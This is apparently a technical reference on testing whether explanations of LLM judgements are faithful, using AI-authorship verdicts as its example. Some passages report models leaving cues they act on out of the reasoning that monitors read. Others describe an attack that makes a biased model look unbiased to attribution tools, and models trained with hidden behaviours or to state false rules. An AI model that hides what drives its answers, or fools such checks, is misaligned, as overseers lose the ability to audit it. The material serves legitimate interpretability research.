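| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the three strongest models, changing the years altered at most four of the 190 verdicts on either question, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker open model, changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas, 29 of them from "human" to "AI". Its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%.

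The dates that Opus 5.5 cited were rarely decisive. The 190 documents came from a larger sample that had 229 fully human texts. At a rate of 9.5%, Opus 5.5 would have argued from dates in about 22 of those texts, but changing the years switched only two of its verdicts on ideas and one on prose to "AI".

Opus 5.5 was much less accurate when it argued from a date. On AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The test with altered years suggests that Opus 5.5 may already have leaned towards "human" for other reasons and cited the date in support, rather than being misled by it.

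The test doesn't rule out that dates had some influence, because removing one weak cue almost never changes a verdict. Comparing log-odds, or even the models' estimates of the AI share, would detect smaller effects than counting changed verdicts. Other signs of a text's age, such as the events it describes, also remain after the years are changed, and they may provide the same information as the date.

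### Self-reports against SHAP

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared models' self-reports with attribution scores. They tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three financial tasks: predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. They asked each model whether each numerical feature, such as a measure of profit, would have a positive, negative or neutral impact. They then calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per task and correlated each feature's SHAP values with the feature itself. They classed the feature's actual impact as neutral if the correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1, and otherwise as positive or negative according to its sign.

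Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Averaged over the tasks, agreement ranged from 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 50% for Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt also asked for a brief reason, the range was 29% to 57%. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models were reacting to the names of the features, since words like "profit" and "liabilities" have strong associations. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels.

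*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same group (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), says in its abstract that self-explanations often fail to match SHAP. But the paper examines two features closely in three models, and five of the six self-reports broadly matched SHAP. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which reported that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, while its SHAP values showed the opposite effect at high ratios.

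A disagreement with SHAP doesn't by itself show that a self-report is wrong. In the study of three tasks, the prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", not how the model had used it. A model could correctly believe that high profits make bankruptcy less likely and still handle the figures badly when it makes predictions. Its self-report would then be true of companies, but the comparison with SHAP would count it as a failure of self-knowledge.

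The SHAP measurements have weaknesses too. The models did little better than chance on the tasks, with an average AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64, so some of the measured directions may be mostly noise. Each case's SHAP values came from only four random orders of the features. A single correlation also can't describe a feature that raises the prediction when its value is very low or very high and lowers it in between.

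Even an exact SHAP value can differ from an accurate self-report because the two describe different things. If either of two stock phrases is enough for the verdict, a model might truthfully report that neither was necessary, although SHAP credits both. For the spelling mistake with a Shapley value of zero, "it depends on the paragraphs" would be a better answer than zero. When a SHAP value and a self-report disagree, the user can change the feature, run the model again and see which one predicts the result.

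### Whether an explanation contains enough

An explanation can be true and still leave out most of what mattered. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. Their test, SCSuff, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input.
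2. The model explains its answer.
3. Working from the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. The model answers the question for these new inputs, and the researchers compare the answers with the original one.

If the answers vary widely, the explanation has left out something that matters. Unlike tests that plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it, SCSuff doesn't require the researcher to guess in advance what the explanation might omit.

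By this measure, the models' explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. The researchers had expected the test to favour the models, because each model generated the new inputs from its own estimate of what they might be. They could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal states, so a probe might be able to flag the worst explanations.

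Nguyen and colleagues also proved that sufficiency depends on which other inputs the test considers. Unless the explanation fully determines the model's output, it can be sufficient for one set of inputs and insufficient for another. The difference can be large for the essay with forty equal cues. Suppose the model explains its verdict by naming five cues, and the test uses other essays that contain those five.

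| The other 35 cues in the new essays | Probability of "AI" |
|---|---|
| All absent | 9.5% |
| Each present half the time | About 59% |
| All present | 95.3% |

The explanation looks sufficient only if the new essays happen to contain the other cues as well. This is a particular problem for authorship, because the model writes the new essays itself. Since they are all AI prose, they would tend to include the unmentioned cues, and an explanation of an "AI" verdict would look more complete than it was. A good explanation of a "human" verdict could look incomplete, because the model might still judge its own imitations to be AI-written.

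*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) proposes testing each feature in a model's top-three list separately. A feature is necessary to the extent that removing it changes the output, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the output when the other changeable information is removed. The test also checks whether any feature the model didn't list scores higher than one it did. Each of the forty equal cues would score zero on both measures, since removing one leaves the verdict at "AI" and keeping only one makes it "human". The test therefore couldn't distinguish a true list of three cues from a made-up one if the made-up cues also scored zero.

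A user can ask the model what change to the text would reverse its verdict, instead of asking for its reasons. The answer is a prediction that is easy to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own decisions. Guiding the models with rationales led to smaller edits that agreed better with human judgements of what mattered, but these edits were less faithful as explanations of the models' decisions.

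This is consistent with the finding that size barely improves sufficiency. A large model may be able to identify one change that would reverse its decision without being able to list everything that contributed to it.

When a judgement depends on many cues, the size of the edit needed to reverse it is informative. If replacing two phrases reverses the verdict, those phrases were important. In the forty-cue example, the edit would have to remove 21 cues, so a preference for small edits would count against the correct answer.

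### When written reasoning leaves a cue out

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is another kind of self-explanation, and developers rely on it to monitor AI agents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied when models that follow a cue in their answers also acknowledge it in their reasoning. Their benchmark, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts containing evidence of a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and 100 without any. The evidence is either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's notes.

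Among answers that follow the preference, the main measure counts only those whose reasoning includes a stated intention to tailor the answer to it. A passing mention of the preference isn't enough. If half of the answers to prompts with cues follow the cue, and 60% of those include such a statement, the rate of unacknowledged use is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of prompts with cues.

All 15 open models acknowledged direct summaries more often than raw material, and cues in the user's message more often than the same text in a tool result. The gap between the user's message and a tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models could generally read the cues, since each of the 11 tested in a separate task identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

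Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Asking the 15 models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven of them. In Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the model more often used cues in the user's message without acknowledging them. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points in any model.

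Models may sometimes have failed to acknowledge a cue because it didn't affect their answer. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side at random could match it about half the time. The average rate of following the cue was between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without a cue, but they don't claim that the cue caused each answer. Chance matches don't easily explain why models acknowledged identical text less often when it came from a tool.

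The difference between summaries and raw material is the more relevant one for authorship. An essay's cues are like the raw material, because a reader has to infer from the text that it hedges a lot or has an even rhythm. If models are less likely to acknowledge evidence they have to infer, their reasoning may omit many of the weak cues behind a verdict. FACE-Eval didn't test this, and its raw cues were also less clear than its summaries.

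### Tying the explanation to evidence

All these explanations are free text, and nothing forces them to agree with a measurement of what the model used. EviDet (2026) trains an evidence map that must be confirmed by masking, and ties the written explanation to that map. This should make the explanation less likely to include plausible reasons that had no effect on the verdict.

How well this works for weak cues depends on the masking method. Masking one piece of evidence at a time would have the same trouble with weak and redundant cues as any other removal test. Masking all the marked evidence together would show its combined effect, but not whether each piece belonged on the map. An explanation restricted to the map also couldn't mention cues without a location, such as an even rhythm.

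## Testing whether an explanation is right

The deletion test, which removes an explanation's top-ranked units, works well when a few cues determine the judgement. When the judgement depends on dozens of weak cues, a perfect explanation and a random one can get similar results.

### What deletion misses

Suppose the forty cues from earlier sections have weights spaced evenly from 0.05 to 0.25 instead of equal weights. Together they still add 6 to the starting log-odds of −3.

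| Cues removed | Log-odds of "AI" | Probability of "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.953 |
| The five weakest | 2.70 | 0.937 |
| Five at random | 2.25 | 0.905 |
| The five strongest | 1.80 | 0.858 |

Removing the top-ranked cues lowers the probability by 9 percentage points when the ranking is perfect and by 5 when it is random, but the verdict is "AI" in every row. A user who sees only sampled verdicts would need nearly 400 answers per version to distinguish the last two rows at two standard errors. By contrast, removing the five strong cues in an earlier example reversed the verdict.

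Reading the log-odds helps. Most random sets of five lower them by 0.5 to 1, so a fall of 1.2 stands out if the user tries many random sets.

Redundant cues can make a correct explanation look wrong. Researchers often pair the deletion test, also called comprehensiveness, with a test of sufficiency, which measures how much the score drops when only the selected units remain. If a correct explanation names one of several redundant cues, that cue would be sufficient but not necessary, because the model could reach the same label from the others. *Lost in Interpretation*, a 2026 study of explanations across languages, also points out that the model could have used other cues, but it treats this pattern as a sign that the model did not rely on the cited evidence.

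The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. In the three-sentence example from the start of this reference, A and B each contain a stock phrase, either of which has the same effect alone as both together, and C contains a hedge. Keeping only A lowers the log-odds by 1 and keeping only C lowers them by 3, so A scores better on sufficiency. Removing A leaves the log-odds unchanged and removing C lowers them by 1, so C scores better on comprehensiveness.

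Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict and the actual change. It depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes one of the three sentences at a time, the removal scores of 0, 0 and 1 predict every change exactly, while the Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 overestimate the first two. If the tester removes all three together, the Shapley values predict the change exactly and the removal scores miss 3 of the 4 units. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that testers must justify their choice by the explanation's purpose.

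### Masked text is unlike real text

An essay with half its sentences missing is unlike almost anything in a model's training data, so its score may fall because the text no longer makes sense rather than because a cue was removed. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that this kind of damage can account for all of an attribution's apparent faithfulness. They also describe an attack that exploits this problem, in which a model discriminates on real cases but appears unbiased on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate.

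Deleting sentences leaves gaps in the text, which is a particular problem when testing explanations of authorship judgements. If the model treats the gaps as evidence of a careless human writer, deleting almost any sentence will lower the log-odds of "AI", and every explanation will look partly right. Sufficiency tests, which keep only the cited sentences, are affected more than deletion tests, because five sentences from a forty-sentence essay hardly read as an essay.

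Masking less abruptly is a partial remedy. *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, a 2025 study of explanations for privacy-protected text, includes "soft" versions of both tests, which blank out part of each token's embedding according to its importance score. The soft versions require access to the model's internals, and a half-blanked embedding is still not a natural input. Replacing sentences keeps the text whole but requires the same controls as rewriting a concept.

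### Removing growing sets

Deletion becomes more informative when the tester keeps going. The table continues the example with weights from 0.05 to 0.25.

| Cues removed | Strongest first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.858 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.818 |
| 20 | 0.264 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.094 | 0.182 |

Removing cues in the order given by a perfect ranking changes the verdict to "human" at the 14th removal. It takes about 20 removals in random order and 27 in reverse order. Removing growing sets of cues also reveals redundant ones, because the score falls once the last of them is gone.

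A test that removes the highlighted text compares two explanations fairly only if it removes the same amount of text for each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that highlight single tokens with others that highlight pairs of longer spans. Five spans contain more text than five tokens, so the study matches the number of tokens removed. It then averages the results over sets of increasing size. However, it counts only changed predictions, so it misses the smaller shifts in the model's output that weak cues cause.

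A deletion test checks how an explanation ranks the cues, not how large it says their effects are, so an explanation that doubled every weight would still pass. If all the cues are equally important, a correct explanation gets no advantage. Larger deletions also make the text less like natural text.

### Methods that favour a place or a word

An attribution method can be biased regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training two small language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance, so over thousands of inputs an unbiased method should have ranked each position as most important about equally often.

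Plain gradients were the most biased towards certain positions in most comparisons. On sequences of full stops and commas, their distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. ModernBERT's explanations tended to be less biased by position than BERT's but more biased towards particular tokens.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the bias in plain gradients, because both scores were close to zero for all six methods tested. Those scores were correct in one sense, since removing a token can't hurt a model that has learned nothing, but they couldn't distinguish a badly biased method from a better one. Part of the bias could also have come from the models, which may have developed tendencies during training that didn't affect accuracy. But the methods disagreed about the same models,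 so at least some of the bias came from the methods.

In a second experiment, the models learned to recognise texts about causes and effects almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues built each text from three sentences of the same class and presented it in all six orders. BERT's explanations were still slightly biased towards the last sentence, most of all in texts without causal language, which the model had to classify by the absence of that language. Kamp and colleagues expect such biases to grow when an explanation includes weaker signals as well as the strongest token, but they did not test this.

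The attribution method that differed most from the others was usually also the most biased, so an outlier among several methods is suspect. Reordering the input is another useful check, although the order of an essay's paragraphs may be a genuine cue.

### Planted cues

All these tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour because nobody knows the true weights, but an experimenter can instead plant cues with chosen weights. For a multi-cue judgement, the experimenter would choose forty properties of a text, draw a small random weight for each, label thousands of texts by the weighted sum, and fine-tune a model on the labels. After confirming that the model learned the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did for their five attributes, the experimenter would test whether an attribution method recovers them.

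Correlation alone is a poor measure of how well a method recovers the true weights. The lasso's shrinkage would leave the correlation at 1 even though it reduces the total from 6 to 4.4. The slope of the recovered weights against the true ones, or the sum of the recovered weights, would show this loss. Noise also lowers the correlation. With a standard error of 0.03 on each recovered weight, even an unbiased method will reach only about 0.89.

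The largest recent experiment of this kind planted decision rules instead of weights. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a certain car, about cases described by ten named fields. Each model followed its own randomly drawn decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to state their true rule, some to state a false one, and some to give no explanation.

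GPT-5.1 was then given ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of one interpretability method, and wrote the rule it inferred. A second model applied that rule to 90 further cases. The table gives results for the models trained without explanations. The last two columns show how closely the fields in the inferred rule matched the correct ones (F1).

| Information given | Accuracy on new cases | Right fields, one-field rules | Right fields, four-field rules |
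|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 92.5% | 34.0% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 86.2% | 37.3% |
| With sparse features | 74.9% | 91.7% | 38.0% |
| With gradients | 77.9% | 97.5% | 48.3% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 98.6% | 56.7% |

Only the gradient-based methods, including relevance patching (a refinement of gradient attribution), gave a reliable advantage. Zhong and colleagues found that raw gradient scores separated the fields in the rule from the others, while the scores from most other methods mainly reflected which field was being scored. When a model had learned to state its true rule, asking it for the rule worked at least as well as any method that examined its internals (81.8% accuracy), but when it had learned to state a false rule, asking was worse than seeing the ten answers alone.

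The rapid decline from one field to four is discouraging for recovering forty cues, but some of it comes from the form of the rules. A tree with four fields has 15 branching points, each with its own condition, and ten random answers reveal few of them. Recovering forty additive weights would be easier in some ways. Pando also names every field in the input, so it can't test whether a method finds a cue the input doesn't name, such as rhythm.

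### Known circuits and shortcuts

Some benchmarks provide a model whose internal computation is known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces their development from Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformers, to InterpBench, whose transformers are more realistic. Most of these benchmarks test only whether a method locates the right components. The paper's own benchmark uses InterpBench to test whether an AI agent can also explain what each component does.

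Known circuits have exposed a weakness in how researchers score circuits in general. To calculate the usual faithfulness score, researchers replace every signal outside a proposed circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the original model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinary language models to check whether the circuit with the better score also agreed more often with the model's answers on new prompts.

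The score often ranked the worse circuit higher. Among circuits that four discovery methods had produced for the ordinary models, it did so in 13% to 24% of pairs. The error rate depended heavily on the choice of replacement signals. In one test on comparing years, it was 4.4% with signals from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. When Geng and colleagues restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong rankings reversed. The parts of the circuit had been working with inputs they would never normally receive, as a whole model does when its text is masked.

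Some disagreement between the two measures is harmless, because a small change in probability can flip an answer near the threshold. But the losses were often too large for this to explain. The preferred circuit sometimes agreed with the model at least 25 percentage points less often.

A simpler test is to plant a shortcut. The experimenter adds a telltale word or template to one class of training texts, confirms that the model relies on it, and checks whether the attribution method highlights it. Sarpong and Commey recommend this for text, where such shortcuts are easy to insert and verify. But a shortcut is normally one strong cue, so a method that always finds it could still miss many weak cues.

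*LIBERTy*, a 2026 benchmark for concept-based explanations, provides known answers without changing the model under test. It generates texts from a fully specified causal process, so it can produce the same text with one concept altered and measure how the model's prediction changes. An explanation should match that change. The method is hard to apply to authorship because a language model writes the texts, so all of them are AI prose.

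### Predicting the effect of an edit

A correct explanation should help someone predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines forward simulation as predicting the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

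In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test of the second kind from behaviour nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, samples a model's responses to real users' prompts, picks out something unexpected and has an AI agent test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

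Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It saw the transcript, either alone or with one of three tools that read the activations of the model being studied, including sparse features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model studied, and they didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

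CHIVE can't detect weak cues because of how it classifies edits. It counts an edit as effective if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15. Removing the five strongest of the forty cues changes the probability of "AI" by 9 points, so CHIVE would count that edit as ineffective. Reaching 50 points would require removing the 15 strongest. For a multi-cue judgement, the predictor should estimate the change in log-odds instead.

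### Simulators that ignore the explanation

The first simulation tests used people. Participants usually predict a model's answers first without explanations and then with them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this design with both human users and language models. Language models cost less than human participants and retain nothing from earlier trials, but they may already be able to produce the answer without the explanation.

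Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how small classifiers would label film reviews, news stories and other texts. They chose texts half of which the classifier labelled correctly, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when they were told the class names but shown no explanations and none of the classifier's answers. Adding concepts, word attributions or written reasons usually improved the scores only slightly.

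Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" caused a different failure. Poché and colleagues added a worthless explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a baseline, using several simulators, and testing on more of the cases the classifier gets wrong.

The problem would be severe for authorship, because frontier models already agree on nearly all verdicts about prose. One model could predict another's verdicts almost perfectly while ignoring its explanation. The explanation could improve those predictions only where the models disagree or where the effects of an edit are hard to guess.

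A master's thesis by Urban (2026), *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, shows how a simulator's own preferences can dominate the test result. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, was given a news article, five summaries and three examples of output from DistilBART, a small summariser. It had to pick the summary that DistilBART had written. It was right 6.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, because it chose the more fluent summary by Llama-3 in 84.5% of cases.

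Urban then added MExGen attributions to the examples, showing which sentences or phrases had most influenced each summary. Accuracy was 5.8% with the top sentence, 6.8% with the top two, and between 4% and 5% with phrases. Once Llama-3's summaries were removed from the options, the judge chose the human-written ones most often. Presenting Llama-3's work as an example of what to avoid helped more than any attribution, but raised accuracy only to 11.4%.

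The attributions may still have been correct. All the summarisers drew on the same opening sentences, so knowing which sentences mattered to DistilBART could not help the judge distinguish it from the others. The judge needed to know about DistilBART's style. Urban reaches the same conclusion, which also applies to authorship verdicts: a reader may know which sentences influenced one verdict and still be unable to predict the verdict on another essay. A larger judge might also have done better.

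### From planted cues to learned ones

Tests with planted cues are useful only if their results carry over to cues that a model picked up in ordinary training, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. An AI agent could often identify the purpose by comparing a model's activations with those of the original model, even on unrelated text. The study concludes that these traces in the activations are artificially strong, and that ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker and more scattered ones.

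Karvonen and colleagues attribute their three tools' success on planted behaviour, and failure on natural behaviour, to where the cause appears. A planted quirk tends to appear in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, where it is harder to pick out from everything else.

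A method's score on planted cues also depends partly on the training used to plant them, as the title of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) suggests. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

Zhong and colleagues argue that if a method can't find three named fields in a clean, artificial rule, it is unlikely to work on a real judgement, even if success on the artificial rule doesn't carry over. Sparse features gave no reliable help with both Pando's planted rules and CHIVE's natural behaviours. CHIVE did not test gradient attribution, the one approach that helped in Pando, so its negative result doesn't contradict Pando's positive one.

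Better training may narrow the gap. The 2025 study recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but this did not help when tried in Pando. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking that a model with a planted behaviour keeps its general abilities and produces natural text and activations. They found that training on preferences between pairs of answers kept models closer to the original than training by imitation did, and that merging models better preserved abilities and naturalness.

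For authorship, it also seems sensible to plant weights on cues the model already represents, such as hedging, rather than on an arbitrary trigger word. Laubrock's fine-tuning relied on cues of that kind. Planted cues are most useful for rejecting methods. A method that fails to recover forty known weights isn't worth trying on a real essay, and one that succeeds must still predict the effects of edits to natural texts.

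### What to report

The reporting checklist by Sarpong and Commey has ten items in three groups:

- The question: the model and score, the units and how the study displays them, and the baseline.
- The method: what "missing" means, how the study samples masks or paths, which mathematical guarantees hold, and the size of the approximation error, with random seeds.
- The evidence: a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness together with one of stability, and the known failures that could apply.

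A sanity check compares the explanation with one for a model that has random weights or was trained on random labels. If the two look alike, the explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned. An example report on a credit-risk model includes a warning that the scores may understate the joint effect of income and the debt-to-income ratio, because the two have a correlation of 0.71.

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and the paper that proposes it describes attribution for large language models as largely unsolved. The checklist includes a measure of faithfulness but not the share of the verdict that the explanation leaves out, which is the figure a reader most needs when a judgement rests on many cues.

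### A worked protocol for an authorship verdict

Suppose a model has judged a student's forty-sentence essay to be AI-written, and we can read the model's log-probabilities. The results below are invented, but the steps are feasible today.

1. **Choose the score.** Turn written reasoning off and use the log-odds of "AI" against "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. The essay scores 3.
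2. **Choose the units and their replacements.** Use sentences. For each one, write a plain alternative with the same meaning and about the same length, so that every version is a complete essay. The version with all forty replaced scores −1, which leaves a difference of 4 to explain.
3. **List cues without a location.** Ask the model for its reasons and treat them as candidates. Test each by rewriting the essay, and compare the result with a paraphrase that leaves the cue alone.
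4. **Try the method on planted cues.** Fine-tune an open model on forty small known weights, mixed with ordinary training data, and check both the correlation and the total of the recovered weights.
5. **Score random versions.** Make 3,000 versions that keep each original sentence with probability one half, and set 500 aside. Fit an ordinary regression to the rest, fixing the constant at −1, first with single sentences and then with all 780 pairs.
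6. **Test the fit.** Measure R² on the 500 unseen versions. Replace growing sets of the highest-scoring sentences and compare them with many random sets of equal size and length.
7. **Check stability and meaning.** Repeat the fit with the question reworded. Outsiders can't randomise a closed model's weights, but they can ask it an unrelated question about the essay, such as whether the spelling is British. If the same sentences come out on top, the scores probably don't concern authorship.
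8. **Predict new edits in advance.** Have someone revise the essay freely, write down the predicted log-odds for each revision, and only then run the model.

In this example, R² on unseen versions is 0.80 for single sentences and 0.87 with pairs. The fitted effects for the essay itself follow.

| Part of the score | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Version with every sentence replaced | −1.0 |
| Five highest-scoring sentences | +1.1 |
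| Other 35 sentences | +2.1 |
| Pairs of sentences | +0.3 |
| Not explained | +0.5 |
| Original essay | 3.0 |

The starting value of −1 has to be explained separately, because the replacements kept the original sentence lengths. In step 3, varying the lengths lowered the log-odds by 0.6 compared with a paraphrase, so having similar sentence lengths counted towards "AI", an effect that could not be measured by scoring individual sentences.

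The report to the student could therefore say that the verdict rests on small effects spread across most of the essay, that the essay's even rhythm also counted, and that one eighth of the difference between the original and the fully reworded version remains unexplained. It should not be a list of five highlighted sentences, which account for little more than a quarter of that difference. It should add that the scores describe why this model answered "AI" and are not evidence that the student used AI.
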